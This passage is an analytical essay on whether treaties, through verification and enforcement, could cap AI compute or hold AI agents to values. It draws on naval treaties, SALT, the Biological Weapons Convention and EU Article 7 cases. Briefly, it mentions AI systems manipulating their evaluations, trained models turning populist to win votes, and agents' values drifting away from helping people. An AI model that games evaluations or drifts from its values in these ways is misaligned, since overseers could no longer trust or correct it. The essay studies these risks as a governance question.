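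Cheating on the protocol earns relatively little, because manufacturers developed good substitutes, and it leaves traces that no government can hide. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries declared almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. The cheating went on for several years before anyone reported it, but the scientists needed no permission to sample the air.

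Most treaties have done less well. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within the drafters' control that seemed able to make these less successful treaties more effective.

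The finding about enforcement fits the deterrence condition, since better inspections achieve nothing if L is zero. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments choose which treaties to give enforcement mechanisms, and they may choose the ones they already intend to keep. Enforcement would then accompany success without causing it. The studies also average over many treaties, and the Montreal Protocol shows that an environmental treaty can succeed. Hoffman and colleagues also found that treaties that had an effect tended to work more by spreading norms among governments than through slower legal processes. If so, some treaties may change what the parties want, which the simple model takes as fixed.

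### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Parties to a treaty often refuse close inspection, even though the deterrence condition seems to favor it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure the other side that it is complying, but not so much that the other side could use the information to attack it or gain an advantage. An inspector who visits every missile base can confirm the number of missiles, but also learns their locations, which the other side could then target.

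This adds a cost to the model. If the treaty is worth V to a party and the inspections cost it s in lost security, it will join only if

V > fL + s

Closer inspection raises the chance of detecting cheating (d), which lowers the penalty the parties need, but it also raises the security risk of being inspected (s). For some weapons, every level of inspection is either too weak to deter cheating or too revealing to accept, so no agreement is possible even though both sides would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together these account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

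In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground ones. Explosions in the air leave fallout that other countries can detect. Underground explosions produce tremors, which the instruments of the time could not always distinguish from small earthquakes, so a country relying on them would have missed some tests and mistaken some earthquakes for tests. Inspectors could have settled the doubtful cases by visiting the sites, but the Soviet leadership regarded such visits as a cover for spying. It offered two or three a year, and the Americans wanted at least seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An article in War on the Rocks recommends this case as required study for anyone designing limits on advanced AI.

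New START avoided the problem for warheads. The host could hide the design of the re-entry vehicles by covering them before the inspectors came in, provided the inspectors could still count them. This worked because the treaty's rule depended on a single fact about the missile, which the parties could reveal while hiding the rest.

Several proposals for AI are meant to do the same. The *War on the Rocks* article suggests starting with computing power, because data centres and their power supplies are large enough to see and an agreement could require their owners to hand over usage logs. A more ambitious step is hardware that uses cryptography to attest to what it has been used for without revealing how a company trains its models.

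The trade-off is probably harsher when inspecting the models themselves, because someone with full access to a model's files could copy the entire model, which an inspector at a missile base cannot do with a missile. Counting chips reveals much less, which is one reason to expect governments to accept limits on chips well before they accept inspections of what a model values.

### What AI agreements have covered so far

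The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, have so far agreed to much less than New START required. In 2024 they affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI talks were one of the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the talks formally, but Washington did not at first issue a matching statement.

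At their summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments went further and agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either side's AI development. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control.

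Incident channels can still be useful, because a government that quickly learns a runaway agent caused an attack on its networks may not mistake the attack for a deliberate one. But these channels only cover events that have already happened, and they rely on the responsible country to report them. A gradual change in what millions of agents value might never produce an incident.

The latest understanding came from Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His account leaves the scope unclear, since he spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Neither government has explained how the arrangement will work,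 according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

A rule requiring human involvement in targeting decisions would be hard to verify even with goodwill. An officer who takes seconds to approve every target an AI system recommends is involved, and so is one who spends an hour checking each target. An outside inspector might find a human at the desk in both cases. The two officers differ in how they are disposed to act when the system is wrong, so this rule is closer to a treaty on values than a limit on warheads is.

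Proposals from researchers are more demanding. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement to prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. The parties would verify the cap mainly by tracking the specialised chips that training requires, which are physical objects that inspectors can count, like warheads. The restrictions on research would be harder to check, since a few people with ordinary computers can make progress on an idea.

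*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two countries might verify such commitments by turning the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. The researchers discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that some are more mature than others. Suitable claims about a training run are easy to think of, such as that it used less than a certain amount of computing power. But nobody yet knows how to turn a goal like "these agents will still care about people in twenty years" into a claim that can be checked.

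Even the checks on computing power need more work. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better tools would let the centres run again for permitted work. In the model's terms, a shutdown is easy to verify but places a heavy burden on honest parties, which the tools would reduce.

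The gain from cheating may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Trump has said of the rivalry with China that "whoever wins AI wins", as Lonergan reports. If each government believes this, g is far more than 10. If g is 1,000, a treaty would need a penalty of more than 1,120, even with inspections that catch 90 per cent of cheats and falsely accuse 1 per cent of honest parties. It is hard to see how either country could impose a penalty that large on the other. Samm Sacks, a researcher on US-China relations at Johns Hopkins University, thought before the September summit that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

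Shlomit Wagman, former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, is more hopeful because she proposes narrower limits. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that neither country gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves or evade oversight. Cheating on a rule against building such systems would therefore bring a smaller gain, and perhaps none. Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sudden jump in computing use or increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations, and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appear. Verification would only need to be good enough to make compliance the rational choice, which is the deterrence condition.

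One of Wagman's triggers, an attempt by an AI system to manipulate an evaluation, comes close to covering values, because such an attempt is evidence of what the system is disposed to do. But this trigger would catch only a disposition that both governments fear. Wagman does not expect them to agree soon on which values advanced AI should serve. Without that agreement, they could not write a rule against drift from those values, even if they could inspect for it well.

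## Where does competition go when a treaty limits what can be counted?

Even if inspectors can check a limit, it may only shift competition to something the treaty doesn't restrict. A model from the economics of pay helps explain when to expect this.

### The model of several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill whatever the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both sides can be right, because a bonus affects how hard teachers work and how they divide their effort.

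Take a teacher who likes the job enough to do some of it without a bonus. She puts effort t₁ into skills that the tests measure and t₂ into skills they don't, and earns a bonus of b for each unit of t₁. She chooses the mix that maximises

(6 + b)t₁ + 6t₂ − ½t₁² − ½t₂² − ½t₁t₂

The sixes are the satisfaction she gets from each unit of teaching, and the squared terms are her growing fatigue. The last term makes each kind of teaching more tiring the more she does of the other. Her best choice is

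t₁ = 4 + 4b/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2b/3

so every unit of effort that the bonus adds to tested skills takes half a unit away from the others. If pupils need both kinds of skill, their overall gain might be t₁ × t₂.

| Bonus (b) | Effort on tested skills | Effort on untested skills | Pupils' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps the pupils. A large one triples the effort on tested skills and leaves them with nothing else.

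Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when workers don't mind how they divide their effort, even a tiny bonus for a measured task draws all of their effort to it. A homeowner who pays a builder extra for finishing on time may therefore lose the builder's attention to detail. If that attention is essential and the homeowner can't measure it, a fixed price is the better contract.

A treaty makes the measured activity less rewarding instead of more, but the same arithmetic applies. Let t₁ be battleships and t₂ be cruisers, which are smaller warships, and start with four units of each. If a treaty bans battleships, the country does best to build six units of cruisers. The two extra units replace half of the banned battleships, so the total falls from eight to six. If the two were perfect substitutes, cruisers would replace all of the battleships. For complements, such as guns and ammunition, which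 are worth more together, a limit on one would also reduce the other.

### Cruisers after the Washington treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 to prevent a race to build battleships. It limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers. It did not limit the number of cruisers, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains, but each cruiser could displace no more than 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 8 inches.

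Navies responded by building cruisers up to the limit. The maximum became the baseline for new designs, according to an article on StMU Research Scholars, a university history site. The first two American classes built under the treaty, the Pensacola and the Northampton, both displaced just under 10,000 tons. The Pensacolas carried ten 8-inch guns and could reach 32 knots, while no American battleship could exceed 21. Pen & Sword Books' summary of *Warships After Washington*, which it published, says the treaty stopped most battleship building for a decade and put more emphasis on large cruisers.

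These ships cluster just below 10,000 tons, which is strong evidence that the treaty shaped them, since the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. The evidence that the treaty increased the number of cruisers is weaker, because Britain wanted dozens of them to protect its trade routes whether or not battleships were limited.

### Warheads after SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972. One limited defences against missiles. The other, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits as 1,054 silos and 710 tubes for the United States, and 1,618 silos and 950 tubes for the Soviet Union. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

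Both countries went on to fit more warheads to their missiles, using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to hit several targets. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) reports that by July 1975 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 450 with one warhead and 550 with up to three, for a total of up to 2,100 warheads with no extra silos. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974, and its strategic warheads increased from 2,550 at the end of 1972 to 7,488 at the end of 1980. SALT I did not restrict MIRVs, as Podvig (2008) points out in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, and its 1979 successor, SALT II, restricted them only moderately.

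Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, had warned in 1969 that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels" (quoted in Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). Smith wanted to ban MIRVs before either side had finished testing them. Satellites and radar could probably detect the test flights, but once a missile was in its silo, only an inspector on site could tell how many warheads it carried. The Soviet Union refused such inspections.

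Richard Nixon's White House did not want a ban. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told senators in June 1972 that SALT I had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. So at least one party accepted the limits partly because it expected to win where they didn't apply. The United States underestimated how fast the Soviet Union would catch up.

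SALT I cannot have caused the American MIRV programme, which Lyndon Johnson authorised in 1965. The first missiles with MIRVs went on alert in August 1970. According to the Historical Statistics of the United States, the country had 2,936 warheads for its land-based and submarine missiles in 1970, 6,254 in 1973 and 7,963 in 1978. Two-thirds of that growth had happened by 1973, the year after the agreement. A 2016 article on the blog Arms Control Wonk attributes the timing of MIRVs to technology and names the Soviet challenge as one of the main American motives.

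The two sides went ahead with MIRVs even though the 1972 treaty limited each to 200 missile-defence interceptors, later 100. The limit might have been expected to restrain MIRVs, since a major justification for them was that they could overwhelm defences. Kieninger writes that Nixon and his advisers understood that a ban on defences would lead almost automatically to a ban on MIRVs. SALT I probably made extra warheads more attractive relative to extra silos, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

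### Torture that leaves no marks

In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali similarly argues that when outsiders watch for torture, police and soldiers who want to continue it turn to methods that leave few marks. In 1971, for example, British security forces in Northern Ireland hooded detainees, forced them to stand against a wall, subjected them to loud noise, and deprived them of sleep, food and drink. These methods can cause extreme suffering, but a victim who complains has no scars to show a court or a journalist.

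Rejali traces many torture techniques that leave no marks to democracies, including Britain, France and the United States, where torturers had more reason to fear exposure. When human rights organisations began to monitor the rest of the world, authoritarian governments increasingly used these techniques too. Unlike the Washington treaty, which did not limit the number of cruisers, the law prohibited torture whether or not it left marks, but monitors could prove only the kind that did.

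The evidence for Rejali's explanation is historical. The timing fits, and he considers alternatives, such as one powerful country teaching the techniques to the others. But torturers hide what they do, and closely watched countries differ from the rest in many other ways. Records of methods are also weak evidence of how much torture there was in total. Monitoring would have done a great deal of good if half the torturers switched to methods that leave no marks and the other half stopped.

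### Manipulation before election day

Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno looked for a comparable effect in 944 elections between 1990 and 2007, in a study described in the Wilson Quarterly's *Are election observers obsolete?* (2012). International observers are good at detecting fraud on polling day, such as stuffed ballot boxes and false counts. They find it harder to establish who did what in the months before, when a government can pressure journalists and civil servants.

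After Armenia's 2003 elections, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe condemned widespread fraud in the voting and counting. Before the 2007 parliamentary elections, the president and his allies encouraged biased news coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for them. Their side won, and the organization's observers judged the elections acceptable.

Across all the elections, Simpser and Donno found that high-quality monitoring was associated with later declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. If monitoring caused these declines, the manipulation that replaced ballot stuffing may have been worse, because a government that controls the press and the civil service can misrule for years, not just corrupt one election.

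But the association may have another cause, because observers do not choose countries at random. If they tend to go where governments are already becoming more repressive, conditions would worsen after their visits whatever the observers did. Simpser and Donno still consider observers useful, because without them governments might return to stuffing ballot boxes.

Governments can also look for more lenient observers. Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, report that the number of organisations doing high-quality monitoring has levelled off, while the number of low-quality ones, known as zombie monitors, keeps growing. AI developers who could pick their own inspectors could also choose lenient ones.

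### Can the rules catch up?

When competition moves to something a treaty doesn't limit, the treaty can still work if governments can extend the limits. The naval powers tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed, largely because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted large ones. They succeeded in London in 1930. The London treaty defined heavy cruisers as those with guns above 6.1 inches, and allowed Britain 15 of them, the United States 18 and Japan 12, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on naval history. It also limited light cruisers, submarines and destroyers. Britain and the United States could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers and Japan 105,500, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, and no destroyer could exceed 1,850 tons.

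Competition then moved again, though not as far. Light cruisers had to carry smaller guns but could still displace up to 10,000 tons. Japan and the United States built large light cruisers with 15 guns each, the Mogami and Brooklyn classes, and Japan later refitted the Mogamis with 8-inch guns. France and Italy never accepted the new limits on cruisers. Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and both treaties' main limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

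The nuclear powers took longer to limit warheads, which START I did in 1991, 19 years after SALT I. Inspectors continued to count re-entry vehicles under New START. Cruisers and warheads are physical objects, so governments could limit them once they agreed on numbers and, for warheads, on inspections.

A complete ban may be easier to enforce than a limit when counting is difficult. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls much more easily than a limit of 2 per cent of each employee's working day. Smith's proposed ban on MIRV tests had the same advantage, because satellites could detect a test but could not count the warheads in a silo.

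Competition that moves elsewhere may also do less harm than the competition a treaty limits. Even the largest cruiser was less than a third the size of the 35,000-ton battleships the Washington treaty allowed. Most of the signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships and saved money, according to a history by the U.S. Navy. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's naval minister, also saw a gain in security. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he accepted limits on Japan's fleet because the Americans would have to reduce theirs.

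But it is hard to know in advance which kind of competition will be worse. The limits on battleships also encouraged navies to convert some hulls into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The treaty did limit carrier tonnage, but in 1922 few people foresaw how powerful carriers would become.

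### From computing power to values

A limit on computing power could similarly lead AI developers to compete through their agents' traits. Suppose each million dollars a developer spends on chips adds two points to its agents' growth. Each million spent retraining the agents to stop helping people who cannot pay adds only half a point, so the developer buys chips. If a treaty then caps its chips, the retraining may become the best remaining use of the money, even though it adds no more growth than before.

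A list of forbidden acts can also shift competition to acts that aren't on the list. If a treaty meets the deterrence condition for fraud, fraud is no longer worthwhile, but flattery and scaremongering still might be. Both of El and Zou's models used more populism in campaign messages after being trained to win votes, and a rule against false statements would not have caught most of it.

None of the four historical cases shows competition moving into values. The admirals and the election riggers found new ways to pursue aims they already had, and the torturers Rejali describes changed their methods because they still wanted to torture. Limits on AI would therefore have to differ from these earlier limits in several ways to change what agents value.

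Competition would put pressure on a value only if the value slowed its holder's growth in every period and giving it up was one of the easiest advantages still available. Developers with a cap on their chips would probably look first for better software and data, which need not affect what their agents care about. The pressure on values would increase as those improvements became harder to find.

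For competition to move into agents' values, those values would also have to be changeable. Shipyards that had built battleships could build cruisers, and MIRVs had already flown when the negotiators signed SALT I. Developers can retrain their agents, and even if they don't, selection can shift the mix of values. But if every party had to use the same few models and could not alter them, competition could change little except the agents' instructions and memories.

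A cap on computing power would shift competition toward the loss of values only if the two were substitutes, as battleships and cruisers were. They might be complements. Agents need computing power to run and to train, so a cap could mean fewer copies and less retraining, and values might then change more slowly. But if the cap left room for only a fixed number of agents, each type could expand only at the expense of another, and competition between them might intensify. None of the experiments described so far separates these effects.

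The loss of a value would also have to be something the parties could not limit later, unlike cruisers, which they eventually did limit. Suppose agents that stopped caring about people who cannot pay also spent less on them. The parties could require a minimum level of spending and check the accounts. Agents could meet that minimum without caring about anyone, which might be good enough for the people who receive the help. But the minimum would not protect people whose needs the parties had failed to foresee, because whether an agent helped them would depend on whether it cared about them.

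## Have treaties ever held states to values?

Some treaties have tried to bind their members directly to a purpose or value, and a few have been in force long enough to have a track record.

### A ban on a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same anthrax culture can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. Because the ban depends on purpose and not on a list of germs, a government cannot escape it by switching to a germ that the drafters had not thought of.

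The disadvantage is that someone has to establish the purpose, and the convention gave nobody that job. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme around the time the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines and came to employ tens of thousands of people. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten 20,000-litre fermenters. Ken Alibek, who ran the plant and later emigrated to the United States, said it could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days in wartime.

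In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

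Inspectors might have caught a programme this large, because making vaccines doesn't require 300 tonnes of anthrax. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans weapons by purpose, and its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023. But a government can grow a biological weapon from a small sample in weeks, so an inspector who finds an idle plant still has to guess what its owners would do in a crisis. Without inspections, a country that kept the rules had no good way to prove it. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969.

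Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, and the negotiators found no level of inspection that avoided it.

The Biological Weapons Convention now binds 189 countries but still has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). At a meeting in Geneva on 7 December 2026 of a working group on strengthening the convention, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned that AI could greatly increase the threat of biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that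 new measures must cover attacks on agriculture and equipment as well as risks that AI creates.

### The European Union's values

The European Union is a more favourable test, because its members share a budget and accept the rulings of a common court, which gives it more authority than most treaty regimes have. But it has no army or police to force a government to comply, and any member may leave.

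Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union commits the members to human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. Under Article 7, four-fifths of the member governments can warn a member by declaring a "clear risk of a serious breach" of these values. If every government except the accused agrees that a serious and persistent breach exists, they can then suspend the offender's voting rights. The legal scholar Niels Kirst recalls that a former president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, called the Article 7 procedure the nuclear option.

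EU institutions have started the Article 7 procedure only twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and neither case led to sanctions (Genovese, 2026, *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*). Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had promised to veto any sanctions on Poland, and Poland could do the same for Hungary. A unanimity rule can work when there is only one offender, but two offenders can veto sanctions on each other. Value drift is likely to affect several parties at once, so a treaty on AI values that required unanimity would probably fail in the same way.

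By November 2025 the other EU governments had held nine formal hearings on Hungary, and the responsible commissioner said there had been no progress on most of the concerns (bne IntelliNews, *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*, 2025). The governments could have sent Hungary formal recommendations, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, notes that they never did.

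### Putting a price on the rule of law

When Article 7 stalled, the EU used financial pressure. It blocked Poland's share of a pandemic recovery fund until the country met three conditions on its judges, according to European Newsroom. The EU's court separately fined Poland €1 million a day over a chamber that disciplined judges. In 2022 Poland replaced the chamber with another, which did not satisfy the Commission.

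The dispute ended after Poles elected a new coalition under Donald Tusk in October 2023. A few months later the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion in EU funds. In May 2024 it withdrew its Article 7 case, finding that there was no longer a clear risk of a serious breach of the rule of law, according to its *Withdrawal of the reasoned proposal under Article 7(1) TEU procedure concerning Poland* (2024). Human Rights Watch's *European Commission Prematurely Ends Rule of Law Scrutiny of Poland* (2024) objected that the government had not yet made all the necessary reforms. The Commission had come close to judging the new government's disposition, because it trusted that the government meant to restore independent courts, mainly on the evidence of a plan and a change of the people in office.

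The EU acted against Hungary under a regulation of December 2020, which lets governments suspend funds when breaches of the rule of law put the EU's budget at risk. Suspending funds takes only a qualified majority, normally 55 per cent of the members with 65 per cent of the population, so one ally could no longer protect Hungary. The Commission proposed in September 2022 to freeze €7.5 billion, and Hungary offered 17 remedies, including an anti-corruption task force, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament insists that the EU must freeze funding to Hungary*.

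In December 2022 the governments settled on €6.3 billion. The same day, Hungary dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and on a global minimum tax for companies (OSW, *Hungary closer to obtaining recovery funds, but still not guaranteed*, 2022). Members of the European Parliament later condemned such "transactional" use of the budget and Hungary's use of its veto to win concessions (European Parliament, *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*). An enforcer that needs the offender's vote on other matters has a reason to accept a weaker penalty.

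Tying the funds to the budget also narrowed what the EU looked at. The breaches that justified the freeze concerned public procurement, prosecutors, conflicts of interest, corruption and the trusts that ran many universities, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*. A government could in principle have fixed all of these and still pressured journalists.

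Other rules let the Commission withhold more money. In December 2023, after Hungary reformed its courts, the Commission allowed it to claim up to €10.2 billion. It kept €11.7 billion suspended, including the original €6.3 billion, partly because of a law on "child protection" and threats to academic freedom and asylum (European Commission). bne IntelliNews reports that the suspended total had reached about €18 billion by November 2025, more than 8 per cent of Hungary's annual GDP.

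Orbán's government made some changes in return for money but kept the child protection law, and in March 2025 extended it to ban Pride marches. The deterrence condition from earlier helps explain this if we drop its assumption that the party that gains from cheating also bears the penalty. In Hungary, the government got gains such as loyal institutions and a popular campaign issue, while the whole country bore the loss of funds. The €18 billion penalty may therefore have weighed less with the government than its size suggests.

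### The Court's judgment

In June 2021, Hungary adopted a child protection law that restricted under-18s' access to content portraying or promoting homosexuality or gender reassignment. The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice over the law in December 2022 (case C-769/22). The European Parliament and 16 member states intervened on the Commission's side. Lobina and Martínez (2026) call that number unprecedented.

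On 21 April 2026 the Court ruled against Hungary on every point (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Values of the European Union*, 2026). It found breaches of rules on services and data protection and of several fundamental rights. It also found a separate breach of Article 2, for the first time against any member, so governments can now lose a case over the EU's values themselves.

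The Court could read the Hungarian law, whose title associated gay people with convicted paedophiles, and work out how the law would stigmatise them. It did not need to find out what ministers felt about gay people, and inspecting a disposition like that is much harder than assessing a law.

De Groot (2026), in *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values*, describes a principle of non-regression in the case law, under which members may not lower their protection of EU values after joining. This is close to a rule against value drift, with the date of entry as the baseline. But under the same case law, only "manifest and particularly serious" breaches can violate Article 2 by themselves. That threshold protects governments from false accusations, but it misses many small steps that add up to a large one. The Court treated the Hungarian law's provisions as a coordinated series, so it can add some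 steps together. It is unclear whether it would do so for unrelated laws passed over ten years.

### The treaty or the voters?

A few days before the judgment, Hungarians had voted Orbán out after 16 years in office. His successor, Péter Magyar, took office in May and soon agreed a timetable with the Commission. It included 27 "super-milestones", such as joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office and strengthening an anti-corruption authority (Euronews, 2026). By the end of August, Hungary had adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation to meet the conditions, according to the minister in charge (Xinhua, *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds*, 2026).

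On 13 October the member governments ended the 2022 freeze and released €4.2 billion (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). The rest of the original €6.3 billion had expired unspent. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for another €10 billion from the recovery fund, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

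The money had been at stake for more than three years under Orbán, but Hungary made most of the reforms within five months of a change of government. Poland's dispute also ended after a change of government. This suggests that voters did more than the treaty to bring both countries back into compliance.

The treaty still shaped what the new government did. The milestones specified which laws to pass and by when, and the money gave the government a reason to hurry. The treaty may also have helped Magyar win, since he had campaigned on getting the frozen funds released. Two countries are too few to estimate how many votes this won.

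The judgment seems to have mattered most for the child protection law, an issue Magyar had largely avoided in opposition. His justice minister said in May that the ruling meant Hungary would have to change the rules (B.T., *Ungarsk regering vil rulle anti-LGBTQ+-lov tilbage efter EU-dom*, 2026). Parliament removed the restrictions in October, which AFP called the first significant step of its kind under Magyar (Meduza, *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions*, 2026). A court ruling can apparently change the policy of a government that is willing to obey it, even on an issue where voters gave no clear instructions.

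It is also easier to confirm that a state has passed new laws than that its habits have changed. Members of a European Parliament delegation concluded in October that the reforms largely met the conditions, but that nobody yet knew whether they would work in practice (Freund, 2026, *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*). The Article 7 case remains open. Tineke Strik, who leads on it in the Parliament, told Genovese that her colleagues would assess "a whole checklist with criteria".

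The members of the European Parliament who assess Hungary's compliance are not neutral either. The Parliament's largest group, which includes Magyar's party, has declared that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's values (EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*). Socialist members want more reforms before the proceedings end, and the question has become part of the bargaining over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026).

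### Coups and slow erosion

Regional organisations have a clearer rule for one kind of attack on democracy. African governments agreed in 2000 to suspend any government that took power unconstitutionally. The Organization of American States has similar rules, and suspended Honduras in 2009 after soldiers put its elected president on a plane to Costa Rica.

The gradual erosion of democracy is often harder to date or attribute than a coup. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), found that open-ended coups and blatant election fraud had become rarer, while elected leaders increasingly weakened courts, the press and the opposition one legal step at a time. The share of successful coup-makers who claimed to be defending democracy and promised elections also rose, from 35 per cent before 1990 to 85 per cent afterwards. Bermeo thinks international pressure is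 part of the reason, which would make this another case of displacement. The end of the Cold War also left many would-be dictators without a patron, so the rules don't fully explain the decline in coups or what followed.

Later figures fit Bermeo's account. *A Third Wave of Autocratization Is Here* (Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg, 2019) attributes about 70 per cent of recent moves towards autocracy to leaders who came to power legally and then undermined democratic rules.

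The African Union responded differently to a constitutional change and a coup in Guinea. In 2020 President Alpha Condé changed the constitution and used the change to win a third term. An African charter already forbade constitutional amendments that undermine democratic changes of government, but the African Union did not suspend Guinea. In September 2021 soldiers overthrew Condé, and the African Union suspended the country within a week.

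Even a visible breach does not guarantee an effective penalty. Africa had at least ten successful coups between August 2020 and November 2025. West African governments imposed heavy sanctions on Niger after its 2023 coup and threatened to invade, but backed down. Niger then left their regional bloc, along with Mali and Burkina Faso. Detection was almost certain, but the soldiers judged that they could bear the penalty.

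### Do human rights treaties work?

Most governments have joined several human rights treaties, and breaking one rarely brings any penalty beyond criticism. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly four decades on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. After accounting for differences such as wealth and war, she found that countries that had ratified a treaty generally had no better records than the rest, and sometimes appeared to have worse ones.

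Hathaway's explanation is that a government earns praise for ratifying a treaty, while hardly anyone checks what it does next. It may even ratify to relieve pressure for real change. Ratification would then be much like a display, since the government would get credit for values it did not hold.

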